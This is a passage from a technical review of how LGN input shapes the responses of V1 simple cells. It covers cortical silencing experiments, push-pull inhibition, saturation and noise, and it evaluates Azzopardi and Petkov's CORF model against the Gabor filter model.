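The Gabor model goes from pixels to V1 in a single step, and so does a network's first layer. In an animal, the retina and the LGN process the image first. Azzopardi and Petkov object to the Gabor model on anatomical grounds, writing that it "short-cuts the LGN". They also object that it lacks cross-orientation suppression, contrast-invariant tuning and response saturation. Leaving out the LGN would explain why the model lacks these properties only if the LGN does something a single filter can't do, and if simple cells respond as they do because of it.

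### What the LGN sends to simple cells

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell gets its orientation preference from a row of LGN cells, but they had no recordings of the connections. In 1995 Reid and Alonso recorded simultaneously from LGN and cortical cells in cats. When one neuron directly excites another, the second tends to fire just after the first, so spike timing reveals which pairs are connected. Connections were likely when an LGN cell's receptive field lay anywhere over a stripe of the simple cell's field with the same polarity, such as an on-centre cell over a stripe where light excites the simple cell. Connections between cells of opposite polarity were extremely rare.

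Priebe and Ferster (2008) review this and other evidence from cats in *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex*. They find the evidence compelling that the layout of the LGN input produces a simple cell's stripes and its initial orientation bias. They are more cautious about monkeys, in which another set of cortical cells, not selective for orientation, probably sits between the LGN and the simple cells. If so, the Gabor model skips at least one more stage for a macaque than for a cat.

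Simple cells also receive a great deal of excitation from other cortical cells, so the connection rule alone doesn't establish how much the connections from the LGN matter. To separate the two sources, experimenters silence the cortex and record the excitation that remains. Ferster, Chung and Wheat (1996), in *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex*, did this by cooling the cortex, which largely shuts down the cortical network but leaves the LGN's synapses working. The voltage changes that visual stimuli produced inside simple cells had almost the same orientation tuning as before cooling. Chung and Ferster (1998) got a similar result when they silenced the cortex with electrical stimulation.

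Lien and Scanziani (2013), in *Tuned thalamic excitation is amplified by visual cortical circuits*, used a more selective method in anaesthetised mice. They gave one class of inhibitory cortical neuron a light-sensitive protein, so that blue light on the cortex made those neurons fire and silenced the others. The light stopped all firing in the 14 cortical cells they checked. They then measured the excitatory currents entering 49 cells in layer 4, which receives LGN fibres, with the light on and off. The LGN supplied 36% of the excitation from drifting gratings and 32% from flashed squares. Earlier estimates from cats were 37% and 46%. The mouse figures are probably a little too high, because LGN cells fire more when the cortex is silent.

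With the cortex silenced, Lien and Scanziani also mapped the LGN input to 18 of these cells, using black and white squares 5 degrees across. In 13 cells they found one region that responded to white squares and one that responded to black. The regions were nearly round, and on average the larger one covered 79% of the smaller, but their peaks were about 5 degrees apart. Subtracting one region from the other gives a bright lobe beside a dark lobe, much like the difference of offset Gaussians that some modellers prefer to the Gabor function. The line between the two peaks also predicted the LGN input's preferred orientation to within 30 degrees in 7 of the 8 cells where they could check it.

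The total amount of LGN input hardly depended on a grating's orientation, but its timing did. Suppose two LGN cells fire at rates that rise and fall between 0 and 10 as a grating drifts past. At the preferred orientation they rise and fall together, so their total swings between 0 and 20. At right angles to it, one may rise while the other falls, so the total stays at 10. The average total is 10 in both cases, but it exceeds a threshold of, say, 15 only at the preferred orientation. On an index from 0 (no preference) to 1 (response to a single orientation), the total LGN input in mice scored 0.03 and the size of its swing scored 0.23. Individual LGN cells were also poorly tuned, so the arrangement of their fields is the likely source of the preference.

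The rest of the excitation, which comes mainly from other cortical cells, favoured nearly the same orientation (20 degrees away on average) and followed the LGN part by about 42 milliseconds. Lien and Scanziani conclude that the cortex mostly amplifies a preference already present in its input. *Binocular matching of thalamocortical and intracortical circuits in the mouse visual cortex* (2016) goes a little further and describes the amplification as linear.

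Results from mice may not fully apply to cats. Lien and Scanziani mention that about 11% of LGN cells in mice are selective for orientation or direction, and later imaging of LGN fibres in layer 4 suggested that mouse cortical cells may inherit some of their selectivity from these cells. If so, some of the processing that happens in V1 in cats happens before V1 in mice.

### When skipping a stage changes nothing

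These experiments show that the biological pathway has more steps than the Gabor model. They don't yet show that the extra steps change the response, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one.

Suppose each LGN cell applies the centre-surround weights (−1, 2, −1) to three neighbouring pixels, and a simple cell subtracts one LGN cell's output from that of its neighbour one pixel to the left. Lining up the weights gives

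$$(-1,\,2,\,-1,\,0)-(0,\,-1,\,2,\,-1)=(-1,\,3,\,-3,\,1)$$

which is an edge profile. For an edge with pixel values 1, 1, 0, 0, the two LGN outputs are 1 and −1, and their difference is 2. Applying (−1, 3, −3, 1) directly to the pixels also gives 2. The two calculations agree for every other image too, since for any LGN weights $d_{ij}$ and any simple-cell weights $a_j$,

$$\sum_j a_j\Big(\sum_i d_{ij}I_i\Big)=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j a_jd_{ij}\Big)I_i$$

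The bracket on the right is a single filter on the pixels, so a Gabor function can represent the whole route from the eye to V1 as long as every stage is linear. Azzopardi and Petkov rely on the same equivalence when their model LGN cells apply a difference of Gaussians directly to the image, without modelling the retina's photoreceptors or ganglion cells.

Cortical amplification doesn't break the equivalence either, if it is linear. Let $s$ be the LGN input, and suppose that cells with the same preferences feed back a fraction $g$ of the response $r$. Then

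$$r=s+g\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{s}{1-g}$$

If the LGN supplies a third of the excitation, $g$ is 2/3 and the response is three times the LGN input. This changes the filter's scale but not its shape.

Priebe and Ferster describe a test of how far this linear account holds. If a cell adds up its inputs linearly, a map of its receptive field should predict how sharply it is tuned to orientation, because long, narrow stripes give sharper tuning than short, wide ones. The measured tuning of firing rates can be three times narrower than the map predicts. This mismatch once seemed good evidence that inhibition from cells with other preferred orientations sharpens the tuning. But in a sample of 18 cells, the predicted widths matched well with those measured from the voltage inside the cell, which reflects the input before the threshold. A linear sum followed by a threshold accounts for the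 sharp tuning, and a first-layer unit with a negative bias has both parts.

### Rectification and push-pull inhibition

LGN cells are not entirely linear. In the edge example, one of the two cells had an output of −1, but no cell can fire at a negative rate. A cell that fires steadily at rest can signal a negative value by slowing down, but the output of a cell that is nearly silent at rest is rectified. Off-centre cells carry the half of the signal that on-centre cells lose this way.

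The effect of rectification on the simple cell depends on the wiring. Suppose the centre-surround signals at two neighbouring positions are 2 and 1, and the simple cell should subtract the second from the first, for a linear response of 1. LGN cells only excite, so the simplest circuit with real cells adds an on-centre input from the first position to an off-centre input from the second. The on-centre cell fires at 2. The off-centre cell has the wrong polarity for its stimulus and doesn't fire, so the second signal isn't subtracted and the total is 2.

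Push-pull inhibition fixes this. The simple cell also receives inhibition that depends on the opposite polarity at each position. Here that is the on-centre signal of 1 at the second position, and subtracting it restores the answer to 1. The repair works for any pair of signals because

$$\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x$$

If inhibition is as strong as excitation, two sets of rectified cells behave exactly like one set of linear cells, so the route is again equivalent to a single filter.

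Azzopardi, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2014), in *A Push-Pull CORF Model of a Simple Cell with Antiphase Inhibition*, describe the usual idea of how the cortex might do this, in which a second cortical neuron with LGN inputs of the opposite polarity inhibits the simple cell. They cite evidence that push-pull inhibition is the dominant kind in simple cells and can silence a cell completely, but acknowledge that explicit biological evidence for this wiring was still missing. In such a circuit, light on an inhibitory region both inhibits the simple cell and withdraws excitation from it, as Hubel and Wiesel had suspected.

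Recordings from inside layer 4 cells fit this picture reasonably well. Inhibition opens channels in a cell's membrane, which raises its conductance (makes it leakier), so experimenters can detect inhibition even when excitation hides its effect on the voltage. Priebe and Ferster report that inhibition and excitation prefer the same orientation, as push-pull requires. A stimulus at that orientation raises conductance by 100% or more, while a perpendicular one rarely raises it by more than 25%.

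But the cancellation seems incomplete. With perfect push-pull inhibition, the positive and negative halves of each cycle of a drifting grating would balance, and the average voltage wouldn't change at any orientation. In 120 simple cells from cats, gratings at right angles to the preferred orientation raised the average voltage 43% as much as gratings at the preferred orientation did. The rise was larger in cells that got a larger share of their excitation from the LGN. A single linear filter would not produce this rise, so here the LGN's contribution is visible in the response.

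When Azzopardi and Petkov simulated a version of their model that adds rectified LGN responses, a pattern at right angles to the preferred one raised the response to the preferred pattern instead of suppressing it, as it does in simple cells. They got suppression only by multiplying the inputs. Adding an LGN stage to a model, even one that rectifies, is therefore not enough to make the model respond like a simple cell.

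### Saturation in the LGN

Priebe and Ferster showed that adding LGN inputs, rather than multiplying them, can also produce cross-orientation suppression, provided the LGN cells saturate as well as rectify.

The response to a drifting grating depends on how far the total input swings as the bars go by. Suppose the preferred grating makes two LGN cells in the row swing by 10 each, for a total of 20. Adding a second grating of equal contrast at right angles, called the mask, doubles the local contrast at points where the gratings' light bars coincide and then their dark bars do. At other points, light bars always fall on dark ones, and the contrast is zero. If one of the two cells is at each kind of point and both respond linearly, they would swing by 20 and 0, and the total would still be 20. But if doubling the contrast raises a cell's swing only from 10 to 14, the total falls to 14. A full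 row also includes cells between these extremes, which lose less.

This drop in the swing comes from saturation. Rectification alone would not produce it, because cutting off the lower half of a sine wave halves its component at the drift frequency, whatever the wave's amplitude. All the contributions shrink by the same factor, so they add up to the same total with the mask as without it.

A mask should have a bigger effect on a weak grating than on a strong one. Alone, the weak grating falls on the steep part of the LGN cells' response curves. With a strong mask present, the cells are already near their limit, so the weak grating can add very little. The measurements Priebe and Ferster report for cats agree closely with their model:

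| Reduction caused by the mask | Strong preferred grating | Weak preferred grating |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted swing of the LGN input | 15% | 50% |
| Measured swing of the voltage | 9% | 52% |
| Measured firing rate | 29% | 89% |

The firing rates drop further because the threshold magnifies any reduction in voltage. They also match the cat data that Zhu and Rozell cite.

For decades the standard explanation had been that cortical cells with different preferred orientations inhibit each other. Priebe and Ferster list several findings that don't fit it:

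- A mask in one eye has little effect on a grating in the other, although most cortical cells respond to both eyes.
- Masks that flicker too fast for most cortical cells still suppress the response.
- Long exposure to high contrast makes most cortical cells much less responsive but doesn't weaken the suppression.
- The suppression starts at the same moment as the response, which leaves no time for a detour through inhibitory cells.
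- Adding the mask lowers the inhibition that the cell receives, along with the excitation.

LGN cells, however, respond to only one eye, follow fast flicker and adapt little to contrast. The last finding on the list is especially hard to reconcile with the old explanation, which held that extra inhibition was the cause.

Another possible explanation in the same pathway was that a mask might cause suppression by overusing synapses from the LGN, which weaken briefly after heavy use. *Origins of Cross-Orientation Suppression in the Visual Cortex* (2006) found that the suppression was too rapid for this. It also measured how LGN cells respond to contrast and found that their responses consistently saturate. Together with rectification and the cortical threshold, this saturation can account for most of the suppression.

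Priebe and Ferster acknowledge that their LGN model predicts the mask should noticeably raise the cell's average input, while recordings don't show a large rise. They suggest that synaptic depression might explain part of the discrepancy after all, and that many simple cells get less than half of their excitation from the LGN.

Saturation in the LGN also helps explain why simple cells' responses level off at high contrast, even for gratings that barely drive them. Each LGN cell's response levels off according to the contrast in its receptive field, whatever the grating's orientation, so the total LGN input to a simple cell levels off whether it is large or small.

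### Noise and contrast-invariant tuning

Saturating inputs alone don't explain contrast-invariant tuning, because they don't prevent the iceberg effect. LGN cells respond at any orientation, so a strong grating at the wrong orientation could excite a simple cell more than a weak grating at the right one. Inhibition could prevent this by cancelling the unwanted input, but then gratings at right angles to the preferred orientation should leave the cell's average voltage unchanged or lower it. The 43% rise in those 120 cat cells contradicts this prediction.

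The explanation Finn, Priebe and Ferster proposed in 2007 depends on noise. A cell's voltage fluctuates from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, so the cell can fire when a fluctuation carries the voltage over the threshold, even if the average voltage stays below it. In 52 simple cells, the standard deviation of the voltage at the peak of the response was on average 38% higher at low contrast than at high contrast.

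Some made-up voltages show why this helps. Suppose the threshold is 10 millivolts above the resting voltage.

| Grating | Average rise (mV) | Standard deviation (mV) | Distance to threshold | Time above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High contrast, at right angles | 4.0 | 2.50 | 2.4 SD | 0.8% |
| Low contrast, preferred | 3.5 | 3.45 | 1.9 SD | 3.0% |
| Low contrast, preferred, if the noise didn't grow | 3.5 | 2.50 | 2.6 SD | 0.5% |

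The low-contrast grating at the preferred orientation produces the larger response even though its average rise is smaller. Without the extra noise, the cell would respond more to the wrong orientation.

When responses are averaged over many presentations, noise also smooths the cell's sharp threshold into a curve that starts near the resting voltage. Priebe and Ferster describe this curve as a power law with an exponent usually between 2.5 and 5. A linear-nonlinear model could include such a curve, but it would use the same one at every contrast. The cell's curve changes with contrast because it depends on the amount of noise, which in turn depends on contrast. A first-layer unit with ReLU has no noise, and its bias is the same for every image.

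Much of this noise seems to come from the LGN. *The Effects of Short-Term Synaptic Depression at Thalamocortical Synapses on Orientation Tuning* (2014) cites evidence from Sadagopan and Ferster that LGN input becomes less variable as contrast rises. The LGN would then shape the response in a way that neither a Gabor filter nor a noiseless model of LGN cells captures.

According to the same paper, contrast invariance also depends on another effect. Gratings at right angles to the preferred orientation raise the voltage less, relative to preferred gratings, than expected from the LGN input alone. The paper calls the mechanism unknown. One candidate is inhibition that has no preferred orientation and grows with contrast. Priebe and Ferster suggest a simpler explanation, that excitation from other cortical cells is nearly absent at right angles because those cells are themselves selective. So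 even if noise accounts for most of the invariance, the cortex probably contributes something.

Contrast invariance of orientation tuning may also be less exact than its name suggests. Most experiments on it in carnivores and rodents showed each grating for several seconds, long enough for cells to adapt to the contrast. Nowak and Barone (2009), in *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, flashed gratings at marmosets for only 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests on one spot during normal viewing. Tuning at intermediate contrast was then about 89% as wide as at high contrast. A threshold predicts narrowing at lower contrast, although the change here is modest. A rectified filter with a small negative bias might therefore match a marmoset cell's response to a brief flash better than a cat cell's response to a grating shown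 for several seconds.

### Normalisation and cortical circuits

Divisive normalisation makes predictions that are worth comparing with those of the LGN account. If the mask's contrast $c_m$ joins the test grating's contrast $c_t$ in the divisor, the response before the final exponent is proportional to

$$\frac{c_t}{\sqrt{k^2+c_t^2+c_m^2}}$$

With $k=0.2$, a mask of 50% contrast lowers the response to a 50% test grating by 27% and the response to a 10% test grating by 59%. Saturating LGN cells produce the same pattern of mild suppression for strong gratings and severe suppression for weak ones. Crossed gratings therefore can't easily distinguish division by a pool of cortical cells from the effect of LGN cells saturating individually.

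The results with two eyes and with fast flicker are more informative, and they favour the LGN as the source of the suppression, at least for patterns within the receptive field. The normalisation equation is still consistent with these results, because it doesn't specify which cells do the dividing. A network that included the division could reproduce much of the suppression without anything resembling an LGN.

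Other kinds of suppression do seem to start in the cortex. Many V1 cells respond less when a grating extends beyond their receptive field. Finn (2007), in *Mechanisms Underlying Response Suppression in Cat Visual Cortex*, attributes this surround suppression to cortical inhibition, despite favouring an excitatory feed-forward explanation for contrast-invariant tuning. When the surround appears, inhibition rises only briefly. This reduces the activity of excitatory cells, which then send less input to neighbouring cells, including inhibitory ones, and the network settles at a lower level of both excitation and inhibition. A recording of only the final state would show a fall in inhibition, which could wrongly suggest that inhibition played no part. The fall in inhibition during cross-orientation suppression therefore calls for some caution too, although the immediate onset of that suppression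 is harder to reconcile with cortical inhibition.

The cortex may also contribute more to orientation tuning than the feed-forward account allows. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* (2024) describes a large simulation based on anatomical and physiological data. Its LGN input has only a weak orientation bias, and connections between its layer 4 cells weakly favour push-pull partners. Longer connections in layers 2 and 3 weakly favour cells with similar orientations. With this one set of rules, the simulation reproduces the orientation tuning of voltages and spikes, simple and complex cells, surround suppression, and changes in voltage variability with naturalistic stimuli.

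A simulation can show that a circuit could work without showing that cats have it. Priebe and Ferster's feed-forward model also reproduces sharp tuning, with a much simpler circuit. The cooling experiments don't clearly decide between the two. They show that the LGN input is tuned when the cortex is largely silent, but if similarly tuned cortical cells normally amplified that input, silencing them would also leave the tuning almost unchanged.

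### Mechanism and response function

The anatomical objection is correct about mechanism whatever the LGN computes, because two routes that give the same output for every image can still behave differently when a part is damaged. In the linear example, silencing the second LGN cell changes the simple cell's profile from (−1, 3, −3, 1) to (−1, 2, −1, 0), which turns an edge detector into a thin-line detector. The same change to the one-step filter would require altering three of its four weights at once. Silencing the cortex is a real experiment of this type. It removes about two thirds of the excitation to a mouse's layer 4 cell and leaves an input with much the same preferred orientation. The experiment has no equivalent in a first-layer unit, which has no recurrent connections.

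Whether the anatomical objection matters for a model's responses depends on which properties of the LGN the model leaves out. Linear filtering in the LGN makes no difference, and push-pull inhibition can in principle cancel the effect of rectification. But no choice of Gabor weights can reproduce the effects of saturation and contrast-dependent noise, so modellers who want these responses have to add the right nonlinearity, in an LGN stage or elsewhere. The LGN stage that Bertoni and colleagues placed in front of their network, for example, ends in a rectifier, whose output never levels off, so it can't supply the saturation that Priebe and Ferster's explanation requires.

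## Simulations comparing the CORF model with the Gabor model

Azzopardi and Petkov designed the CORF (Combination of Receptive Fields) model in 2012 to address their objections to the Gabor model. A CORF cell multiplies the responses of model LGN cells. In simulations it behaves more like a simple cell than a Gabor filter does, although its receptive-field map looks much like the filter's.

### How the model works

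The first stage consists of model LGN cells. Each on-centre cell subtracts a wide Gaussian from a narrow one with half its standard deviation:

$$D_\sigma(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi(0.5\sigma)^2}\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2(0.5\sigma)^2}\right)-\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

(The published equation has the two terms in the opposite order, which would give an off-centre cell, but the paper's description requires this order.) An off-centre cell has the same weights with the signs swapped. Both Gaussians sum to 1, so uniform light has no effect. The response $c$ of each cell is the weighted sum of the image, with negative values set to zero.

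The second stage consists of sub-units, each of which pools neighbouring LGN cells of one polarity. Azzopardi and Petkov liken a sub-unit to a branch of a simple cell's dendrite. To decide where the sub-units go, they show the model an example edge, draw circles around a point on the edge, and place a sub-unit wherever the LGN responses along a circle reach a peak. Their published example uses a vertical edge in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with $\sigma=5$ and circles of radius 18 and 34. It has eight sub-units:

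| Polarity | Radius (pixels) | Angle (radians) | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Share of the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 34 | 1.48 | 3.1 | 33.9 | 0.9% |
| On | 34 | 1.66 | −3.0 | 33.9 | 0.9% |
| On | 34 | 4.62 | −3.1 | −33.9 | 0.9% |
| Off | 34 | 4.80 | 3.0 | −33.9 | 0.9% |
| Off | 18 | 1.41 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 24.1% |
| On | 18 | 1.74 | −3.0 | 17.7 | 24.1% |
| On | 18 | 4.55 | −2.9 | −17.8 | 24.1% |
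| Off | 18 | 4.88 | 3.0 | −17.8 | 24.1% |

The paper lists the values in the first three columns, and the rest follow from its formulas. The sub-units lie in two lines, with on-centre ones on the bright side of the edge and off-centre ones on the dark side. They are about 3 pixels from the edge because an edge excites LGN cells of this size most at roughly that distance (the exact optimum is $0.68\sigma$, or 3.4 pixels).

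A sub-unit's response is a blurred reading of the LGN responses around its position:

$$s_i(x,y)=\sum_{u,v}G_{\tau_i}(u,v)\;c_i(x+\rho_i\cos\varphi_i+u,\;y+\rho_i\sin\varphi_i+v),\qquad \tau_i=\frac{2+0.9\rho_i}{6}$$

Here $\rho_i$ and $\varphi_i$ are the radius and angle from the table, $c_i$ is the response of LGN cells of the right polarity, and $G_{\tau_i}$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau_i$, cut off at three standard deviations. The blur lets the cell tolerate an edge that is slightly bent or out of place. It is wider for the outer sub-units (5.4 pixels) than for the inner ones (3.0). Azzopardi and Petkov justify this by noting that LGN receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze. The analogy is loose because $\rho_i$ is the distance from the centre of one cell's receptive field rather than from the centre of gaze.

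The output is a weighted geometric mean of the $n$ sub-unit responses:

$$r=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,\omega_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i\omega_i},\qquad \omega_i=\exp\left(-4.5\,\frac{\rho_i^2}{\rho_{\max}^2}\right)$$

If any sub-unit is silent, the output is zero, however strongly the others respond. Azzopardi and Petkov call this a "soft AND function" in *Contour Detection by CORF Operator*, a companion paper from the same year. They also say that they know of no anatomical or physiological evidence for weighting the inputs by distance. The weighting was a design choice that gave better results than plain multiplication.

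Because of the weights, each outer sub-unit has almost no influence on the output unless its response is zero. Halving the response of one outer sub-unit lowers the output by only 0.7%, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers the output by 4%, but cutting it to zero reduces the output to zero. Real LGN cells often fire a little at rest, and even a tiny background input would prevent an outer sub-unit from silencing the cell.

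### The tests against the Gabor model

Azzopardi and Petkov gave the Gabor function a wavelength of $2.5\sigma$ and an aspect ratio of 0.5 so that its receptive-field map would be similar to CORF's. In Ringach's terms, this Gabor function has an $n_x$ of 0.4 and an $n_y$ of 0.8, so it is longer and more striped than the receptive field of the typical macaque cell.

They first checked that CORF behaves like a simple cell. As they shifted a grating across the receptive field, the response alternated between high and low, whereas a complex cell's would have stayed steady. They then mapped the receptive field by simulated reverse correlation with random black-and-white images. The map showed an excitatory region beside an inhibitory one, which wasn't obvious in advance for a model that multiplies. CORF and the Gabor model therefore have similar maps but different operations, like units A and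 B.

At all four contrasts tested, CORF's response fell to zero well before the edge was at right angles to the preferred orientation, and its tuning width stayed the same. The Gabor model had no such cut-off unless a threshold was added, and its tuning then widened as contrast increased, which is known as the iceberg effect. Azzopardi and Petkov plotted CORF's tuning curves beside those of a cat cell recorded in 1982.

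The published geometry explains why CORF's response practically disappears in the simulated tuning curve beyond 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Turning the edge moves some on-centre sub-units to its dark side, where rectification sets the response of every LGN cell in their pools to zero. For an edge through the centre of the field, the first pool stops responding at about 47 degrees, which agrees with the simulation.

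In the last of these tests, Azzopardi and Petkov added a horizontal edge as a mask to the preferred vertical edge. As the mask's contrast rose, the CORF model's response fell, while the Gabor model's stayed the same. Simple cells' responses also fall, but Azzopardi and Petkov didn't compare the size of the model's drop with recordings.

### Which step produces the gains

CORF differs from the Gabor model in two main ways, since it has an LGN stage and it multiplies. In an appendix, Azzopardi and Petkov separate the two by replacing the geometric mean with a sum and keeping everything else:

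| Test | Gabor model | CORF with a sum | CORF with multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge at right angles | No response | Responds | No response |
| Range of angles without a threshold | Every angle except 90 degrees | Every angle | Limited |
| Tuning width with a threshold | Widens with contrast | Widens with contrast | No threshold needed |
| Adding a mask at right angles | No effect | Raises the response | Lowers the response |

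The version that adds LGN responses instead of multiplying them has the same cells in the same places, but it does worse than the Gabor model on two of these tests. The multiplication therefore makes the difference, although it silences the cell only when a rectified LGN response is zero.

A small example shows why the mask has opposite effects. Suppose the preferred edge gives each of two sub-units an input of 10. The mask's bright side raises one input by 4, and its dark side lowers the other by 4. The sum is still 20, but the geometric mean drops from 10 to $\sqrt{14\times6}\approx9.2$. If a stronger mask changes each input by 12, rectification sets the lowered input to 0, so the sum rises to 22 and the geometric mean falls to 0.

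CORF's tuning curve keeps its shape as contrast changes because doubling the contrast doubles every sub-unit response, and therefore their weighted geometric mean. Any rectified filter without a threshold has the same invariance. Multiplying the sub-unit responses, rather than adding them, limits the range of angles to which CORF responds. The Gabor model and a version of CORF that adds the responses can limit this range only with a threshold, which removes the contrast invariance.

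By the same reasoning, multiplication cannot produce response saturation, because the output doubles when the contrast doubles. In their companion paper, Azzopardi and Petkov attribute all three properties to multiplication, but in their main paper the response levels off only after they pass the LGN responses through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

With the sigmoid added, the orientation tuning may no longer be exactly invariant to contrast. Suppose one of two sub-units gets a quarter of its usual input at some oblique angle. Without saturation, the geometric mean is half its peak at every contrast. If each input $x$ first becomes $x/(x+0.5)$, the response is 53% of its peak at a contrast of 0.1 and 71% at a contrast of 1, so the tuning widens as contrast rises. The response still falls to zero beyond a fixed angle only if the sigmoid maps zero to exactly zero, which a standard sigmoid doesn't.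 Azzopardi and Petkov report the tuning curves for the plain model and saturation for the modified one, so they don't show that a single version has both contrast-invariant tuning and saturation.

Plain CORF also differs from two other explanations of cross-orientation suppression, divisive normalisation and saturating LGN cells, in how suppression depends on contrast. If the test pattern and the mask both become ten times weaker, adding the mask still reduces CORF's response by the same percentage. In the normalisation formula, the 27% reduction calculated earlier for two patterns of 50% contrast shrinks to 3% when both have 5% contrast. Saturating LGN cells would also cause little suppression at low contrast, where their responses are still roughly proportional to contrast. Weak crossed patterns would therefore be a good way to test for multiplication.

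### Contour detection

Azzopardi and Petkov also compared how well the models find the outlines of objects in photographs. They ran each model at 12 orientations and kept the largest response at each pixel. They then thinned the resulting lines and applied a threshold to get a black-and-white contour map, which they compared with outlines drawn by people. A detected pixel counted as correct if it matched a drawn one within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood. The score is

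$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the fraction of detected pixels that are correct and the recall $R$ is the fraction of drawn pixels that the model finds. For each image, they took each model's best score across nine scales and all thresholds.

CORF scored higher on 30 of the 40 images in a set from the University of Groningen, and where the Gabor model won, the margin was tiny. CORF also did better on average on 300 images from a Berkeley set, and the companion paper reports the same for 500. All these results are highly significant statistically. However, a paired $t$ value grows with the number of images, so dividing it by the square root of that number gives a better idea of the advantage:

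| Images | $t$ | Average advantage, in standard deviations of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Groningen, 40 | $t(39)=4.39$ | 0.69 |
| Berkeley, 300 | $t(299)=3.88$ | 0.22 |
| Berkeley, 500 | $t(499)=4.95$ | 0.22 |

If the differences follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.22 means CORF does better on about 59% of images. The same calculation gives 76% for the Groningen set, close to the actual 75%. So CORF's lead on the larger Berkeley set is real but modest. Azzopardi and Petkov note that the Berkeley outlines were meant for dividing pictures into regions and that they leave out some real contours, such as the stripes on a shirt.

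CORF's contour maps contain less texture than the Gabor model's and preserve sharp corners and smooth curves better, which suggests where its advantage lies. Multiplication could explain the reduced texture, since a stray blade of grass may excite one sub-unit but is unlikely to excite all of them. But the appendix doesn't report contour scores for a version of CORF that adds the sub-unit responses instead of multiplying them, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from multiplication and how much from the LGN stage or the arrangement of the sub-units.

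Contour detection is a doubtful measure of biological accuracy. Azzopardi and Petkov use it because they assume that the main function of simple cells is to find contours, but the sparse-coding account gives these cells a different function. Melotti, Heimbach and colleagues (2020), in *A robust contour detection operator with combined push-pull inhibition and surround suppression*, acknowledge that the best convolutional networks have F-scores above 0.8 on the Berkeley test images and are approaching human performance, yet nobody would conclude that these networks contain the best models of simple cells. Melotti and colleagues reply that a single local filter can't be compared with a full network of many learned filters. That is a fair engineering point, but it implies that a contour score depends on much more than how closely a unit resembles a neuron.

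### Adding push-pull inhibition

Azzopardi and colleagues extended the model in 2014 with push-pull inhibition. The new cell combines two CORF cells of opposite polarity:

$$R=r_{\text{push}}-k\,r_{\text{pull}}$$

The pull cell prefers the same edge with light and dark swapped, and $k$ sets the strength of its inhibition. The parameter $\beta$ moves the pull cell's on-centre and off-centre columns apart, which makes its orientation tuning broader than the push cell's. Recordings suggest that inhibition in the cortex is also more broadly tuned than excitation.

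With $\beta=0$, the same subtraction would not help a Gabor filter, because a filter and its negative can't both have a positive output. In CORF, each sub-unit collects responses from an area, so a noisy patch can excite the push and pull cells at the same time. The subtraction removes part of this response to noise. Azzopardi and colleagues tested this with an edge hidden in noise made from 100 randomly oriented gratings. Push-pull inhibition improved the signal-to-noise ratio in all nine test images, which covered three contrasts and three noise wavelengths.

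Azzopardi and colleagues also tested whether CORF's preferences for orientation and spatial frequency are independent, as they are in most but not all simple cells. Without inhibition, the preferences were almost perfectly independent, scoring 0.96 and 0.99 on two measures that run from 0 to 1. Stronger inhibition made them less independent, and a moderate amount gave values close to the average for 52 recorded neurons. By changing only the inhibition, they could imitate two quite different cells from an earlier study.

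The paper's abstract also lists spatial-frequency tuning that changes with contrast as a property of the new model. But like saturation, this property comes from the sigmoid applied to the LGN responses. It appeared only when the sigmoid was used, both with and without the inhibition.

The contour test was stricter this time, because each model had to use one scale and one threshold setting for the whole image set. Azzopardi and colleagues chose $\beta$ and $k$ on the Groningen images and kept them for the Berkeley ones. Of the 500 Berkeley images, the push-pull model scored higher than:

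- the basic CORF model on 434
- a Gabor filter with inhibition from its surroundings on 377
- a Gabor-based model of a complex cell, also with surround inhibition, on 451
- the Canny edge detector, a standard method from 1986, on 437

The Gabor filter with surround inhibition beat the push-pull model more often than the basic CORF model did. The number of wins doesn't show their margins, and these results don't compare the inhibited Gabor filter with basic CORF directly. But they suggest the original ranking of CORF above Gabor might not hold once the Gabor filter has inhibition too.

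Melotti and colleagues later added surround inhibition to the push-pull model, which further improved the contour maps on both image sets. On the Berkeley images, two versions gave absolute $t(499)$ values of 14.83 and 22.86. These correspond to 0.66 and 1.02 standard deviations, considerably more than CORF's original lead over Gabor, although the scoring was different. They kept the pull strength of $k=1.8$, which Azzopardi and colleagues had chosen for its contour score rather than from any recording. At this value, the inhibition is nearly twice as strong as the excitation it opposes.

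Engineers have found other uses for the CORF model. *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (2021) describes a version called COSFIRE that traces blood vessels in images of the retina. *Convolutional Neural Networks Exploiting Attributes of Biological Neurons* (2023) uses push-pull CORF to prepare images for a network.

### Whether simple cells multiply

CORF's main advantages depend on multiplication, so it works as an account of mechanism only if neurons can multiply. Azzopardi and colleagues call the biological mechanism "still an open research question", but argue that the AND-like operation follows earlier proposals that a simple cell fires only when all its aligned LGN inputs are active. Azzopardi and Petkov chose "Combination" over "Product" in the model's name so that they could change the output function later.

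Some neurons appear to multiply. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded from fruit fly cells that detect the direction of motion. They found that excitation has a more than additive effect when it arrives just as inhibition stops. This makes sense physically, because closing inhibitory channels makes the membrane less leaky, so the same current changes the voltage more. *Multiplicative processing in the modeling of cognitive activities in large neural networks* lists other reports of multiplication, in attention, locating sounds and combining the two eyes' signals, among other functions. But according to an older paper on locusts, *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks*, the firing threshold was the only single-neuron operation with clear experimental support.

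The fly result shows that a neuron can multiply two signals of different kinds. A CORF cell has to multiply eight or more excitatory signals and must not respond if any one of them is silent. *Ventral-stream-like shape representation*, a later paper on filters for whole shapes, justifies the geometric mean by reporting that it worked better than several forms of addition and by citing evidence from human perception that the brain multiplies when it processes shape. Both arguments concern later stages of vision than the simple cell.

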